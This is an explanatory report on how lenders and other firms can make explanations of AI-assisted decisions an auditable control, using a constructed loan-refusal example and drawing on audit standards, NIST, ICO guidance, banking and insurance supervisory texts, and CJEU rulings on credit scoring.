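# Explaining AI decisions to auditors and affected people as part of a control framework

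## What it means to make explanation a control

Banks, insurers, employers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or support decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or what an insurance policy costs. An explanation of such a decision describes, in terms its reader can follow, how the system works or why it produced a particular result. A person who is refused needs an explanation to contest the refusal. Supervisors need explanations to check that a firm is obeying the law, and the firm needs them to notice when its own model has gone wrong. Unlawful discrimination and underpriced risk can go undetected when nobody can explain a model's results, according to *Managing explanations*, a paper by Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

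To make explanation a control rather than a courtesy to customers who ask, a firm has to write down what the explanation must achieve, assign someone to produce it, keep evidence that they did, and have someone else check.

### A constructed loan refusal

In a hypothetical case, a lender starts every applicant at 650 points and deducts points for certain facts on file. An applicant needs 565 points to be approved. One applicant has a low income, high debt and a missed payment.

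| Fact on file (constructed case) | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | 650 |
| Low income | −30 | 620 |
| High debt | −40 | 580 |
| Missed payment | −50 | 530 |
| Low income and high debt together | −20 | 510 |

She scores 510, which is 55 points short, and the lender refuses her.

The last deduction applies only to people with both low income and high debt. Low income alone lowers the score by 30 points and high debt alone lowers it by 40, but together they lower it by 90. The extra 20 points come from the combination, so assigning them to income or debt requires choosing a convention. Attribution methods, which divide a score among its inputs, each have such a convention built in.

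### Controls and how auditors test them

A control is a rule, check or procedure meant to keep a named risk within limits. *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, divides controls into policies, which set out what management expects, and procedures, which put those policies into effect. In the constructed case, the risk is that a refused applicant receives reasons that did not determine her score. The lender's policy might be that every refusal letter gives the real deductions. Its procedure might be that a credit officer compares each letter with the stored score sheet and initials the sheet before the letter goes out. That check is preventive, while a monthly review of letters already sent would be detective, because it would find errors only after they had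 reached applicants. GAO advises managers to put preventive controls first where they can, because correcting a mistake afterwards usually costs more.

Every control serves a control objective, which is the result it must secure, stated so that someone can check it. "Customers receive clear reasons" is a poor objective, because two honest reviewers could read the same letter and disagree. "Each refusal letter lists every deduction applied to the applicant's score, and no others" is better, because reviewers can compare the letter with the deductions. *AS 2201* similarly defines a control objective as a specific target against which to evaluate controls. This standard comes from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditing American listed companies, and it deals with errors in financial reports. Applying it to loan letters is an analogy, but a fair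 one, since GAO uses nearly the same tests for controls over operations and legal compliance.

Auditors assess the design of controls before their operation. The design is effective if every necessary control exists and would meet its objective when staff carry it out as written. Suppose the hypothetical lender's officers check each letter against a printed list of three standard reasons, but the list omits the joint deduction for low income and high debt. Even if the officers make no mistakes all year, every affected letter will fail to account for 20 points.

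To find a fault of that sort, an auditor reads the procedure, watches the work and talks to the people who do it. Often the best way is a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one case from start to finish, using the same documents and systems as the staff, and asks them at each important step what they think the procedure requires. GAO adds an intermediate question, which is whether the organisation ever implemented the control. Credit officers may never have opened a procedure, even if it is well written.

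Operating effectiveness is whether staff carried out the control as written over a period. GAO asks whether the control was applied at the relevant times, how consistently, and by whom or what. The person applying it also needs the authority and competence to do so. A well-designed control fails in operation if an officer initials a day's letters without opening the score sheets, or opens them but cannot understand them. If the organisation used substantially different controls at different times in the period, GAO has management evaluate each one separately. That rule will matter for any lender that changes its model, and therefore how it produces reasons, halfway through the year.

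The PCAOB ranks the evidence an auditor can gather by how much it usually proves. In ascending order:

- inquiry, such as asking the credit officer whether she checks the letters;
- observation, such as watching her check some;
- inspection of documents, such as reading the initialled score sheets;
- re-performance, such as taking a stored application, working out the 510 again and comparing the deductions with the letter.

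Inquiry alone is never enough for an auditor to conclude that a control works. Finding no errors through other checks is not enough either, so the auditor must test the control itself. This second rule is especially important for explanations, because an applicant who receives a plausible but false reason has no way of knowing it is false. A lender that receives few complaints about its letters therefore has very little evidence that they are true.

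Under AS 2201, a control can be effective despite some deviations. GAO likewise asks for reasonable rather than absolute assurance, because people make mistakes, managers override procedures, and staff sometimes collude.

### Who does which part of the work

Many organisations divide responsibility for controls using the Three Lines Model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised in July 2026 and issued as one of its *Statements of Position* (2026). The first line is the managers who run a process and own its risks and controls. The second line is specialists, for example in compliance or risk, who advise, monitor and challenge the first. The third line is internal audit, which gives the board independent assurance and stays out of management decisions.

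ISACA, a professional association whose members include many IT auditors, applies the scheme to AI. The first line identifies and treats the risks of the AI systems it runs, the second makes sure policies, procedures and controls exist, and the third tests whether the controls are complete and working. In the constructed case, the credit department would run the score and send the letters, compliance would write the rule on what a letter must contain, and internal audit would check a sample of letters against the score sheets.

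The boundaries between the lines are less clear in practice. In *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, the risk commentator Marks complains that the 2026 wording for the second line is so broad that it fits a great many departments, and that information security belongs to both the first and second lines. Explanations can raise the same problem. A data science team may choose the technique that extracts reasons from a model and also advise compliance on whether those reasons are any good. Someone outside the team needs to check the reasons, whichever line the organisation puts the team in.

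Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed the guidelines that financial authorities issue on model risk management, the discipline of building, validating and monitoring models safely. Under most of these guidelines, internal audit is expected only to assess how well the firm has carried out its own framework, while validators independent of a model's developers judge whether the model is conceptually sound. Internal audit can therefore issue a favourable report because the validators did their work on time, without forming its own view of the model.

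Two other parties, the external auditor and the provider, are outside the three lines. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders do not see internal audits of AI as credible and independent, partly because firms seldom share the results. The provider is the company that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the one that uses it to make decisions. If the constructed lender had bought its score from a provider, it would still have to answer for the result. Under GAO's standards, management remains responsible for the controls over work it has given to an outside firm.

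### Explainability, interpretability and transparency

Control objectives for AI often use the words "explainable" and "interpretable", but official publications disagree about what they mean. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, for example by saying why it recommended refusing an application. They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, and therefore how it arrived at that recommendation.

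The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the two terms the other way round. In its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework it is now revising, explainability concerns a system's mechanisms and answers "how", while interpretability concerns the meaning of its output and answers "why". Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge the conflict in a footnote. Usage also varies within finance. They quote American bank regulators who define explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, which is closer to NIST's definition than to the one Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use.

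The difference between these definitions can determine whether a model complies with a policy. If a policy requires every credit model to be interpretable, a deep neural network, with its thousands or billions of interacting parameters, would fail under the Financial Stability Institute paper's definition. Under NIST's, the same network might pass, because the lender could often manage the risk by communicating why the system made a particular recommendation. An auditor has to find out what the policy means by "interpretable" before testing anything against it.

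From here on, this report uses "explainability" and "interpretability" as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues do. Explainability concerns the reasons for a model's outputs, and interpretability concerns understanding its inner workings. The distinction helps auditors separate models that a person can read directly from models whose behaviour a person can only describe from outside. An interpretable model is also explainable, but the reverse does not hold. The constructed lender's rule is interpretable because anyone can apply it by hand. A lender with a neural network would need a post hoc method, which derives reasons from a model after it has produced its output, and would then have to ask whether those reasons were true of the model.

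Explainability is also a matter of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may get the answer "yes, to a certain extent", as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it, and how much is enough depends on the context and on who is asking. But an auditor needs a clear criterion to test against, and "the model shall be explainable" does not provide one. The control's objective must therefore specify who must be able to understand what, and how closely the reasons must match the model.

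NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it, and notes that a transparent system can still be inaccurate or unfair. If the hypothetical lender published its scoring table, it would be more transparent, but an applicant who could not understand the table would still lack an explanation. Verma and colleagues distinguish both ideas from auditability, the capacity of a system to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against set standards. Auditability depends on documentation, traceable data and access to logs, and an organisation can have all of these for a model that nobody can interpret.

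### Two kinds of explanation and three readers

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), also distinguishes between process-based and outcome-based explanations in *What goes into an explanation?*. Process-based explanations cover how people designed, tested and governed a system, while outcome-based explanations cover why a particular decision came out as it did. The distinction applies to all six types of explanation that the ICO describes, from the rationale for a decision to its impact.

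In the constructed case, a process-based explanation would cover who approved the 565-point threshold, what evidence supported deducting 50 points for a missed payment, and when anyone last tested the rule. An outcome-based explanation would give the applicant's score of 510 and the four deductions behind it. Either explanation can be sound while the other is bad. A lender may have excellent test records and still send this applicant a letter that cites only her income. An accurate letter may also list deductions that nobody approved.

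How much of each to supply depends on the reader. The ICO names three audiences: staff who use the output and must explain it to others, people affected by the decision, and auditors or other outside reviewers. Supervisors belong with the last group. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that most existing requirements do not distinguish between audiences, even though a consumer and a regulator can hardly use the same document.

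The loan officer in the constructed case has to decide what to do with a score of 510 and what to tell the woman in front of him. He would want to know which facts produced the score, how far it falls below the threshold, and whether he has the authority to depart from it. He also needs some idea of when the score is unreliable. The ICO asks for training on this so that staff neither rely on a system too much nor dismiss it out of distrust. If his own judgement plays a real part in the refusal, the explanation has to cover how he reached that judgement as well as how the rule produced the score.

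The applicant's interest is narrower and more urgent. She would want to know which facts counted against her, so that she could object if, say, the missed payment was not hers. If the facts are right, she would want to know what would have to change for the lender to say yes. She also needs the name of a team that can review the refusal. The model's validation history would not help with any of this, although she might reasonably want to know that the lender treats people like her fairly.

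An auditor would start from the same refusal but ask for the version of the rule in force that day, the stored inputs, the approval for the threshold, and the letter. With these she could recalculate the score of 510 and check whether the letter's reasons match the deductions. A match would show that the letter explained this one applicant's refusal correctly. To judge the control, she would also need to see how officers handled the other refusals in the period. To judge whether a missed payment should lose an applicant 50 points, she would need the evidence the lender used when it set the rule.

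## Where control frameworks put explainability

When an auditor asks the hypothetical lender for the evidence behind its 50-point deduction, she could be testing its explanations, the soundness of its model or the fairness of its lending. Which of these she records depends on the lender's control framework, the published set of principles or controls on which the lender based its own controls.

Frameworks differ in where they put explainability. British guidance treats explanation as the main category and puts fairness, safety and many other topics under it. NIST lists explainability as one of the properties of a trustworthy system. Bank and insurance supervisors deal with it mainly through their model risk rules, many of which imply it without using the word. Auditors working from different frameworks would examine different records and could miss different faults.

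### Explanation as the heading

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the Alan Turing Institute divide explanations of AI decisions into six types. For each type, the ICO sets out what an organisation may have to show.

| Type | Question it answers | What the organisation may have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why did the system reach this result? | Which inputs, interactions and parameters mattered most, and how they translate into plain reasons that fit the person's situation |
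| Responsibility | Who runs the system, and who can review the decision? | Who is accountable at each stage, from first design to delivery of the explanation |
| Data | What information went in? | How the organisation collected, checked and used its training data, and which data it used in this decision |
| Fairness | Does the system treat people equitably? | Representative data, justifiable design, non-discriminatory results and properly trained staff |
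| Safety and performance | How well does the system work? | How the organisation measures accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and with what results |
| Impact | What could the decision do to the person and to society? | How the organisation assessed possible effects beforehand and how it will monitor them |

Rationale is closest to the everyday meaning of "explanation". The ICO includes interactions between inputs in the rationale, so the hypothetical lender would have to explain the 20 points it deducts when low income and high debt occur together. A data explanation would tell the applicant where the record of her missed payment came from. That may be more useful to her than the rationale, since she can prove a record wrong more easily than she can challenge a scoring table.

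The responsibility explanation is almost entirely about process, but the ICO still wants the lender to tell the applicant how to ask for a human review, how long it will take and what the reviewer will consider. The lender can give her a team to contact rather than a named individual. If the lender bought the system, the explanation should include information about the provider.

Fairness has the longest list of requirements. An organisation should say which formal definition of fairness it chose and why, and should look for proxies, inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity. For the individual, the ICO suggests checking whether someone similar but of a different ethnicity or gender would have received the same decision. The constructed lender would pass that check automatically because its table has no entry for either characteristic, so changing the applicant's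 gender leaves her score at 510. An auditor would need evidence about the design to find out whether low income works as a proxy, which the check would not reveal.

The ICO accepts that an organisation may be unable to guarantee a model's accuracy for an individual. It asks organisations instead to show staff the model's test results, with their uncertainty, on the same screen as its output. Impact explanations should often come before the decision, when people can still choose whether to take part. For example, an applicant might want to know in advance whether a refusal would show on her credit record.

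Organisations choose among the ICO's six types of explanation according to the decision and the audience, and the ICO does not expect everyone to receive all six. The list is therefore more useful for planning explanations than for drafting a letter.

ISACA's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Audit Toolkit* applies the ICO's six types of explanation to auditing. It is a library of controls, each designed to meet the explanation objectives in those six types, with suggested evidence and assessment methods. The controls come from many sources, including the security catalogues NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, the EU's AI Act, Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework and lists of known attacks on machine learning systems. As a result, a restriction on who may edit a model sits under the same heading as a rule about refusal letters. In the constructed case, an auditor could treat the log of changes to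 the scoring table as evidence for the safety and performance explanation, even though no applicant will read it.

The hypothetical lender could turn the ICO's request for test results on screen into a control objective: "Whenever a loan officer opens a score, the screen shows the latest test results for the version of the scoring table that produced it." An auditor could pick twenty refusals, identify the version that produced each score, and compare the results on the officer's screen with the test report for that version. A figure left over from an earlier version would count as a failure.

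The lender would have to write that objective itself. In *AI ガバナンスに関する情報提供*, a review for ISACA's Tokyo chapter, 小林, 今本, 妻川 and colleagues (2025) welcome the toolkit's specific evidence and assessment methods but find no criteria for passing or failing an item. They add that there are very many items, that some of the questions are abstract, and that the toolkit assumes a company builds and manages the whole system. A firm that calls an outside AI service from its own software may find the toolkit hard to apply. Without common criteria, two lenders could use it on the same facts and reach opposite conclusions.

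### Explainability as one property among several

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, has no such hierarchy. It lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The others are validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; privacy protection; and fairness, with harmful bias managed.

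This list separates performance from explanation. If the constructed table led the lender to refuse many people who would have repaid, an auditor would count that against its validity, however clearly the lender explained it.

NIST organises the work on these characteristics into four functions. "Govern" applies to every stage of an organisation's risk management, while "map", "measure" and "manage" apply to particular systems at particular stages. For refusal letters in the constructed case, the lender might:

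- govern, by deciding which department answers for the letters;
- map, by listing who needs reasons and what they need them for;
- measure, by comparing a sample of letters with the score sheets;
- manage, by correcting the template when the comparison finds an error.

An objective for this characteristic has to cover both "explainable" and "interpretable" in NIST's sense, meaning how a system works and what its output means. The hypothetical lender could write: "Any loan officer who handles refusals can recalculate a score and state what it means for the application, using only the documents the lender provides." An auditor could test this by giving several officers the stored application and checking whether they arrive at 510 and can say that it is 55 points short. An officer who calculates 510 but thinks it is a borderline result would fail the second part.

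NIST is revising version 1.0 of the framework and has been extending it through profiles, which adapt it to a technology or sector. NIST issued a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure, in April 2026. A lender whose policy refers to "the NIST framework" should state the version, or its auditor may not know which text to test against.

ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023 and is the first standard for AI management systems, according to GSDC's *ISO 42001 AI Audit Toolkit (Checklist + Template)*, a training company's guide for organisations preparing for audit. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation directs its work, and explainability is one of many things it might cover. In the constructed case, an auditor of the management system would look for a policy on refusal letters,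 a manager responsible for it, and signs that someone reviewed the results and acted on them. All of this could be in order at a lender whose letters omitted the joint deduction, so the auditor would still need to compare letters with score sheets to catch the omission.

### Explainability inside model risk management

Model risk is the possibility that a firm will be harmed by relying on a model that is wrong or that staff misuse. From April 2011, the main American text on the subject was SR 11-7, issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks.

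Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed SR 11-7 and similar guidelines from other countries and found that only a couple mention explainability explicitly. The rest imply it through other duties, such as independent validation, that are hard to carry out when nobody can explain a model's results. Developers have to document a model's theory, logic and limitations, and many of the guidelines expect boards to understand models well enough to challenge them. SR 11-7 also expected business units to be able to question a model's assumptions when its outputs did not seem to make sense.

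Most of these duties grow with a model's risk rating. A hard-to-explain model that a bank uses for important decisions will probably get a high rating, which brings more frequent and more intensive checks. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that the guidelines make explainability most important for the models that lack it.

#### The American guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The guidance mentions interpretability once, in its discussion of conceptual soundness, where validators assess a model's design, assumptions, data and developmental testing. The agencies write that it may be important to evaluate the theory behind the construction of some models, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking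 to other models" may be more practical for others.

Because the agencies offer these as alternatives, a bank could choose benchmarking and never find the reason for a decision. If a validator runs a second scoring method on the example lender's applications from last year, and the two methods agree on 96% of refusals, that is some evidence that the table is sound. But the loan officer still has no reason to give the applicant, and the comparison won't reveal a mistaken assumption that both methods share.

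An auditor also cannot report a departure from SR 26-2 as a breach. The agencies say it sets no enforceable standards and that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism, although they may still act on violations of law or on unsafe practices that stem from poor model risk management. The auditor would therefore have to take criteria from the bank's own model policy, using SR 26-2 as a guide to whether that policy is reasonable. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

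The guidance covers less than its title suggests. The agencies exclude generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they consider both new and quickly changing. They also exclude simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Whether the constructed scoring table is covered depends on how the lender set its deductions. If the lender estimated them from past defaults, the table is probably a model. If a manager picked round numbers that seemed about right, it probably is not, and the guidance would not cover the refusal even though the lender had less evidence for it.

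On the same day, the OCC withdrew two documents that bore more directly on loan decisions: its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models and a handbook for examiners last updated in 2021 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the handbook defined AI explainability as the extent to which bank personnel reasonably understand AI decision processes and outcomes. It also told examiners to assess whether a bank's model ratings took explainability into account. SR 26-2 offers no replacement definition of explainability.

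In the bulletin, the agencies also said they planned to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Separately, the OCC (2026) has a framework for examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". Despite the name, the framework covers ordinary business such as credit decisions, payments and customer service, as well as AI agents. None of its sixteen components has explainability in its title, and the closest are "Documentation & Auditability" and "Reporting & Transparency".

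#### Canada's Guideline E-23

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) is more explicit. OSFI's *Guideline E-23* takes effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions, including banks and insurers. It brings explainability into successive stages of a model's life:

- When someone proposes an AI model, its owner considers how much transparency and explainability the use requires, and whether a "black box" would need alternative controls.
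- Standards for data, such as accuracy and traceability, serve partly to make the model and its outputs easier to explain.
- During development, the institution sets explainability requirements, which may vary with the model's purpose, its autonomy, the law and its effect on customers.
- An independent reviewer may then evaluate whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.
- At deployment, the institution reviews the requirements again and passes explanatory outputs to the people who need them.

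An auditor can follow this sequence from one document to the next, but there is less to follow after deployment. OSFI's expectations for monitoring cover performance, drift and changes in use, but have no separate item on explanations. Its minimum list of facts for a model inventory includes the version, approved uses, limitations and date of the last review, but not the explainability requirement. The auditor would have to look for that requirement in the development documents and ask whether anyone had checked, a year after deployment, that the reasons given for decisions still matched the model.

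OSFI's *Guideline E-23* covers more systems than SR 26-2. Its definition of a model includes judgemental assumptions that turn data into results, so the round numbers used by the manager in the constructed example would qualify. It also covers generative AI. OSFI told firms in a letter that the guideline's principles do not vary with the type of algorithm.

The same letter answers firms' questions about "black box" products from outside suppliers and about vendors unwilling to share documentation. OSFI made no exception for either and left each institution responsible for getting adequate documentation. The American agencies acknowledge that a bank might not receive a vendor's code, data or methodology, but they also say the principles of model risk management still apply. The strictest rule that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report comes from the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, which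 forbids a firm to consider a third-party model fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Many British firms would struggle to meet such a rule. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, half the respondents said they only partially understood the AI they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

The example lender could base a control objective on E-23's review stage: "No version of the scoring table goes live until a reviewer who did not build it has recorded how much explanation the use requires and whether the table provides it." The auditor would start with the inventory and compare each version's deployment date with its review date. If a version went live in June but was reviewed in August, the control failed, even if the reviewer found no problems. If the review came first, the auditor would read it to see whether it addressed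 explanation at all.

#### The insurance supervisors' paper

The International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) has members from more than 200 jurisdictions. Its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025) advises supervisors on applying the Insurance Core Principles, the global standards for the sector, to insurers that use AI. The paper adds no new requirements.

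The paper falls between the NIST approach and the banking one. It gives transparency and explainability their own chapter, alongside chapters on governance, robustness and fairness, but that chapter draws its authority from older principles on risk management, internal controls and the treatment of customers. According to the summary by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, supervisors should require insurers to explain the outcomes of their AI systems meaningfully, especially where those systems materially affect consumers or solvency. Claims decisions and disputes about them deserve particular care. If a complex model is hard to explain, the insurer could use it only to challenge or fine-tune a more traditional model, or add safeguards such as human oversight.

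An auditor of an insurer would therefore begin with materiality, asking which AI systems affect consumers or solvency enough to need a meaningful explanation, and who decided this. She would also ask whether the explanations suit their readers. The IAIS expects auditors and supervisors to need fuller technical information than policyholders.

### What an auditor can miss

When a control framework treats explainability as only one item on a list, a lender can assign each item to a different team, and every team can succeed while the applicant still goes without an answer. Suppose the lender's privacy team deletes applicants' data after ninety days, and its credit team shows that refusal letters are accurate on the day they go out. Both teams meet their objectives, but if an applicant disputes her refusal in the fifth month, nobody can recalculate her score.

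Treating explainability as a separate category also makes it easier to overlook what explanations contribute to the other checks. The IAIS reports that supervisors have often seen higher profit margins on loyal insurance customers than on new ones, which typically means that loyal customers pay more without actuarial justification. A fairness team can find the price gap by comparing premiums, but it has to examine what drove the model's prices to learn whether they reflected the customers' risk or their willingness to pay. An insurer could complete its fairness and explainability reviews without anyone doing this.

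Model risk management has a different gap, in its treatment of customers. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues observe that existing guidelines do not explicitly cover a firm's responsibility towards the customers its models affect. SR 26-2 defines model risk by the potential for adverse financial consequences, and one false refusal letter costs a bank very little. OSFI does better because it includes effects on customers among the factors that can raise a model's risk rating. Even so, an applicant's right to be given reasons has to come mainly from other law.

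Making explanation the heading brings the customer back into the framework and requires the lender to account for fairness, data and performance together. But the central question, why the lender made its decision, can get lost among the others. Suppose the hypothetical lender has sixty controls, ten for each of the ICO's six explanation types, and all of them work except the ten for rationale. An auditor who reports a single result will say that 83% of the explanation controls are effective, even though every refused applicant may be receiving false reasons.

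Auditors can also mistake a good explanation of a system for evidence that the system is good. If a lender fully and honestly discloses that its model wrongly refuses one in three creditworthy applicants, an auditor who tests only the explanation will find nothing wrong. This is a bigger problem for the ICO's list used alone than for ISACA's toolkit, whose controls come partly from security standards and so require the safeguards themselves. The case is simpler under NIST's list, because the model would fail on validity whatever the lender disclosed.

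The hypothetical lender could avoid most of these faults by borrowing from each framework. It would set a separate objective for the reasons behind individual refusals, and its auditor would report on that objective separately. It would also write the need for explanations into the controls that affect them. The retention rule would keep an applicant's data for at least as long as she can dispute the decision, and the fairness review would examine the individual deductions as well as the refusal rates.

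## Who is owed an explanation and what it must contain

An applicant's right to reasons comes mainly from data protection and consumer credit law, not from the rules on model risk. Some of these laws apply only when the decision is fully automated, while others apply to any refusal of credit, even one that a manager made by hand. Before a lender sets a control objective for its refusal letters, it has to know which duties apply, which company must answer, who may ask, and what the answer must contain.

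The broadest European duty is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with her explicit consent. Article 15(1)(h) lets her ask the controller, the organisation that decides why and how her data are used, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the consequences for her. The controller normally has a month to reply.

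### When a score is itself a decision

Credit agencies answered requests for an explanation by saying that they only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected that argument on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023).

SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court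 of Justice of the European Union.

The CJEU considered the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It readily found that the processing was automated, because SCHUFA was profiling OQ, that is, using her personal data to evaluate her. The effect on her was significant because, on the Wiesbaden court's findings, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. An agency therefore makes an automated decision when it calculates a score on which a lender "draws strongly".

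The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have decided anything. She could ask the bank, but a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score.

According to Bird & Bird's *CJEU decision on algorithmic transparency and secret protection*, a law firm's commentary on the ruling, the same scoring activity may or may not fall under Article 22, depending on how a business uses the result. An agency could therefore sell the same score to two banks and owe an explanation only to the customers of the bank that relies on it.

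A lender that calculates its own scores needs similar evidence because it has to know whether its officers or its software make the decisions. In the constructed case, suppose 400 applicants scored below 565 last year. If the officers approved three of them, the lender would struggle to argue that the officers were deciding. The argument would be much stronger if they had approved ninety and recorded their reasons. An auditor should ask for those figures before accepting a policy that "all decisions are made by staff".

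The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package of changes to EU digital law. In March, the digital rights group EDRi wrote in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that a compromise text circulating in the Council appeared to drop that change.

### The ten-euro phone contract

*SCHUFA* established that an agency could owe an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the CJEU considered what that explanation must contain.

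An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a contract costing €10 a month, telling her that her credit standing was insufficient. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit assessments to other companies. Yet her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025).

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company appealed, but in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it, finding that it had neither provided the information nor adequately explained why it could not. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had already done enough, so she took the matter to Vienna's administrative court.

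That court had a generous idea of what she was owed. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss commentary on banking law, its list included:

- the data that went into each factor;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that the company had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value;
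- other people's scores under the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after.

With all of this, CK could have recalculated her score and checked whether the company treated other people the same way. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of it.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation had to let her understand which of her personal data the company had used and how. People need this information because they cannot properly use their Article 22 right to contest an automated decision without knowing how it was made. A company owes the explanation even if its system is complicated.

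The words "actually applied" are especially important for an auditor. A leaflet saying that lenders consider income, debts and payment history would be accurate for almost any lender, but CK would learn nothing from it about her own refusal. A specific explanation could also fail by describing last year's model instead of the version in force on the day of the decision.

The CJEU held that neither a bare mathematical formula nor a detailed account of every step is a sufficient explanation, because these are not concise and intelligible. So the hypothetical lender could not answer a request by posting its scoring rules and leaving the applicant to work out the rest. The GDPR also does not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm.

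The CJEU suggested one form that an adequate answer might take. As the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), puts it, the company could tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. In the constructed case, changing one fact at a time gives these results:

| Single change (constructed case) | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 560 | Refused |
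| Income not low | 560 | Refused |
| Debt not high | 570 | Approved |

Removing either low income or high debt also removes the joint deduction of 20 points. The missed payment took more points off the applicant's score than any other single entry, but without it she would still have been 5 points short. High debt is the only fact whose removal would have got her the loan. She could not learn this from a list of deductions ordered by size.

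The CJEU said only that the Vienna court could find such information sufficient in a case like CK's. The applicant might learn that lower debt would have helped, but she would not learn from this where the record of her missed payment came from. Bird & Bird complain that the judgment gives no detailed criteria for when information is "meaningful", especially if the algorithm is complex.

### Trade secrets as a ground for refusal

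Dun & Bradstreet argued that its scoring logic was a trade secret. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets can limit the right to an explanation, but a company that relies on one must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores on the Vienna court's list.

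Access has to be weighed against trade secrets case by case. A country cannot have a rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is at stake, and datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* identifies section 4(6) of the Austrian data protection act as the provision at issue.

German consumers gained something similar in October 2026, when the Federal Court of Justice rejected SCHUFA's blanket reliance on trade secrecy and held that the company must explain how it weighs each type of data (Rijo, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, 2026). The judges also criticised six appeal courts for demanding too much proof from consumers and sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing.

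Even so, the consumer's position is weaker than it sounds. The CJEU set no criteria for the weighing, as Bird & Bird point out, so neither side can predict the result with much confidence. The consumer may also wait years for it. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the CJEU's judgment, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna.

A lender that buys its scores therefore needs a contractual right to obtain the scoring method from the provider. Without that right, if a regulator asks for the method, the lender cannot start the procedure that might protect the secret. A suitable control objective would be: "For every score it buys, the lender can give the supervisory authority a description of the method within ten working days." An auditor can test this by asking the lender for one of these descriptions.

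### Consumer credit

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) deals specifically with loans, and member states had to apply their national versions from 20 November 2026. In France, borrowers have been able to ask for an explanation and a human review since then, according to La Pause Info's *Crédit refusé après une analyse automatisée* (2026).

Article 18(8) applies when a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, whereas the GDPR's right depends on a decision made solely by automated means. If a loan officer seriously considers a scoring system's recommendation before refusing a loan, Article 18(8) still applies, but Article 22 of the GDPR may not.

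On request, the creditor must give the consumer a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She may also give her view and ask for a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive treats all of this as a right to human intervention, so an automated reply would not satisfy it, however detailed. When the creditor refuses credit, it must tell her about the automated processing, her right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision.

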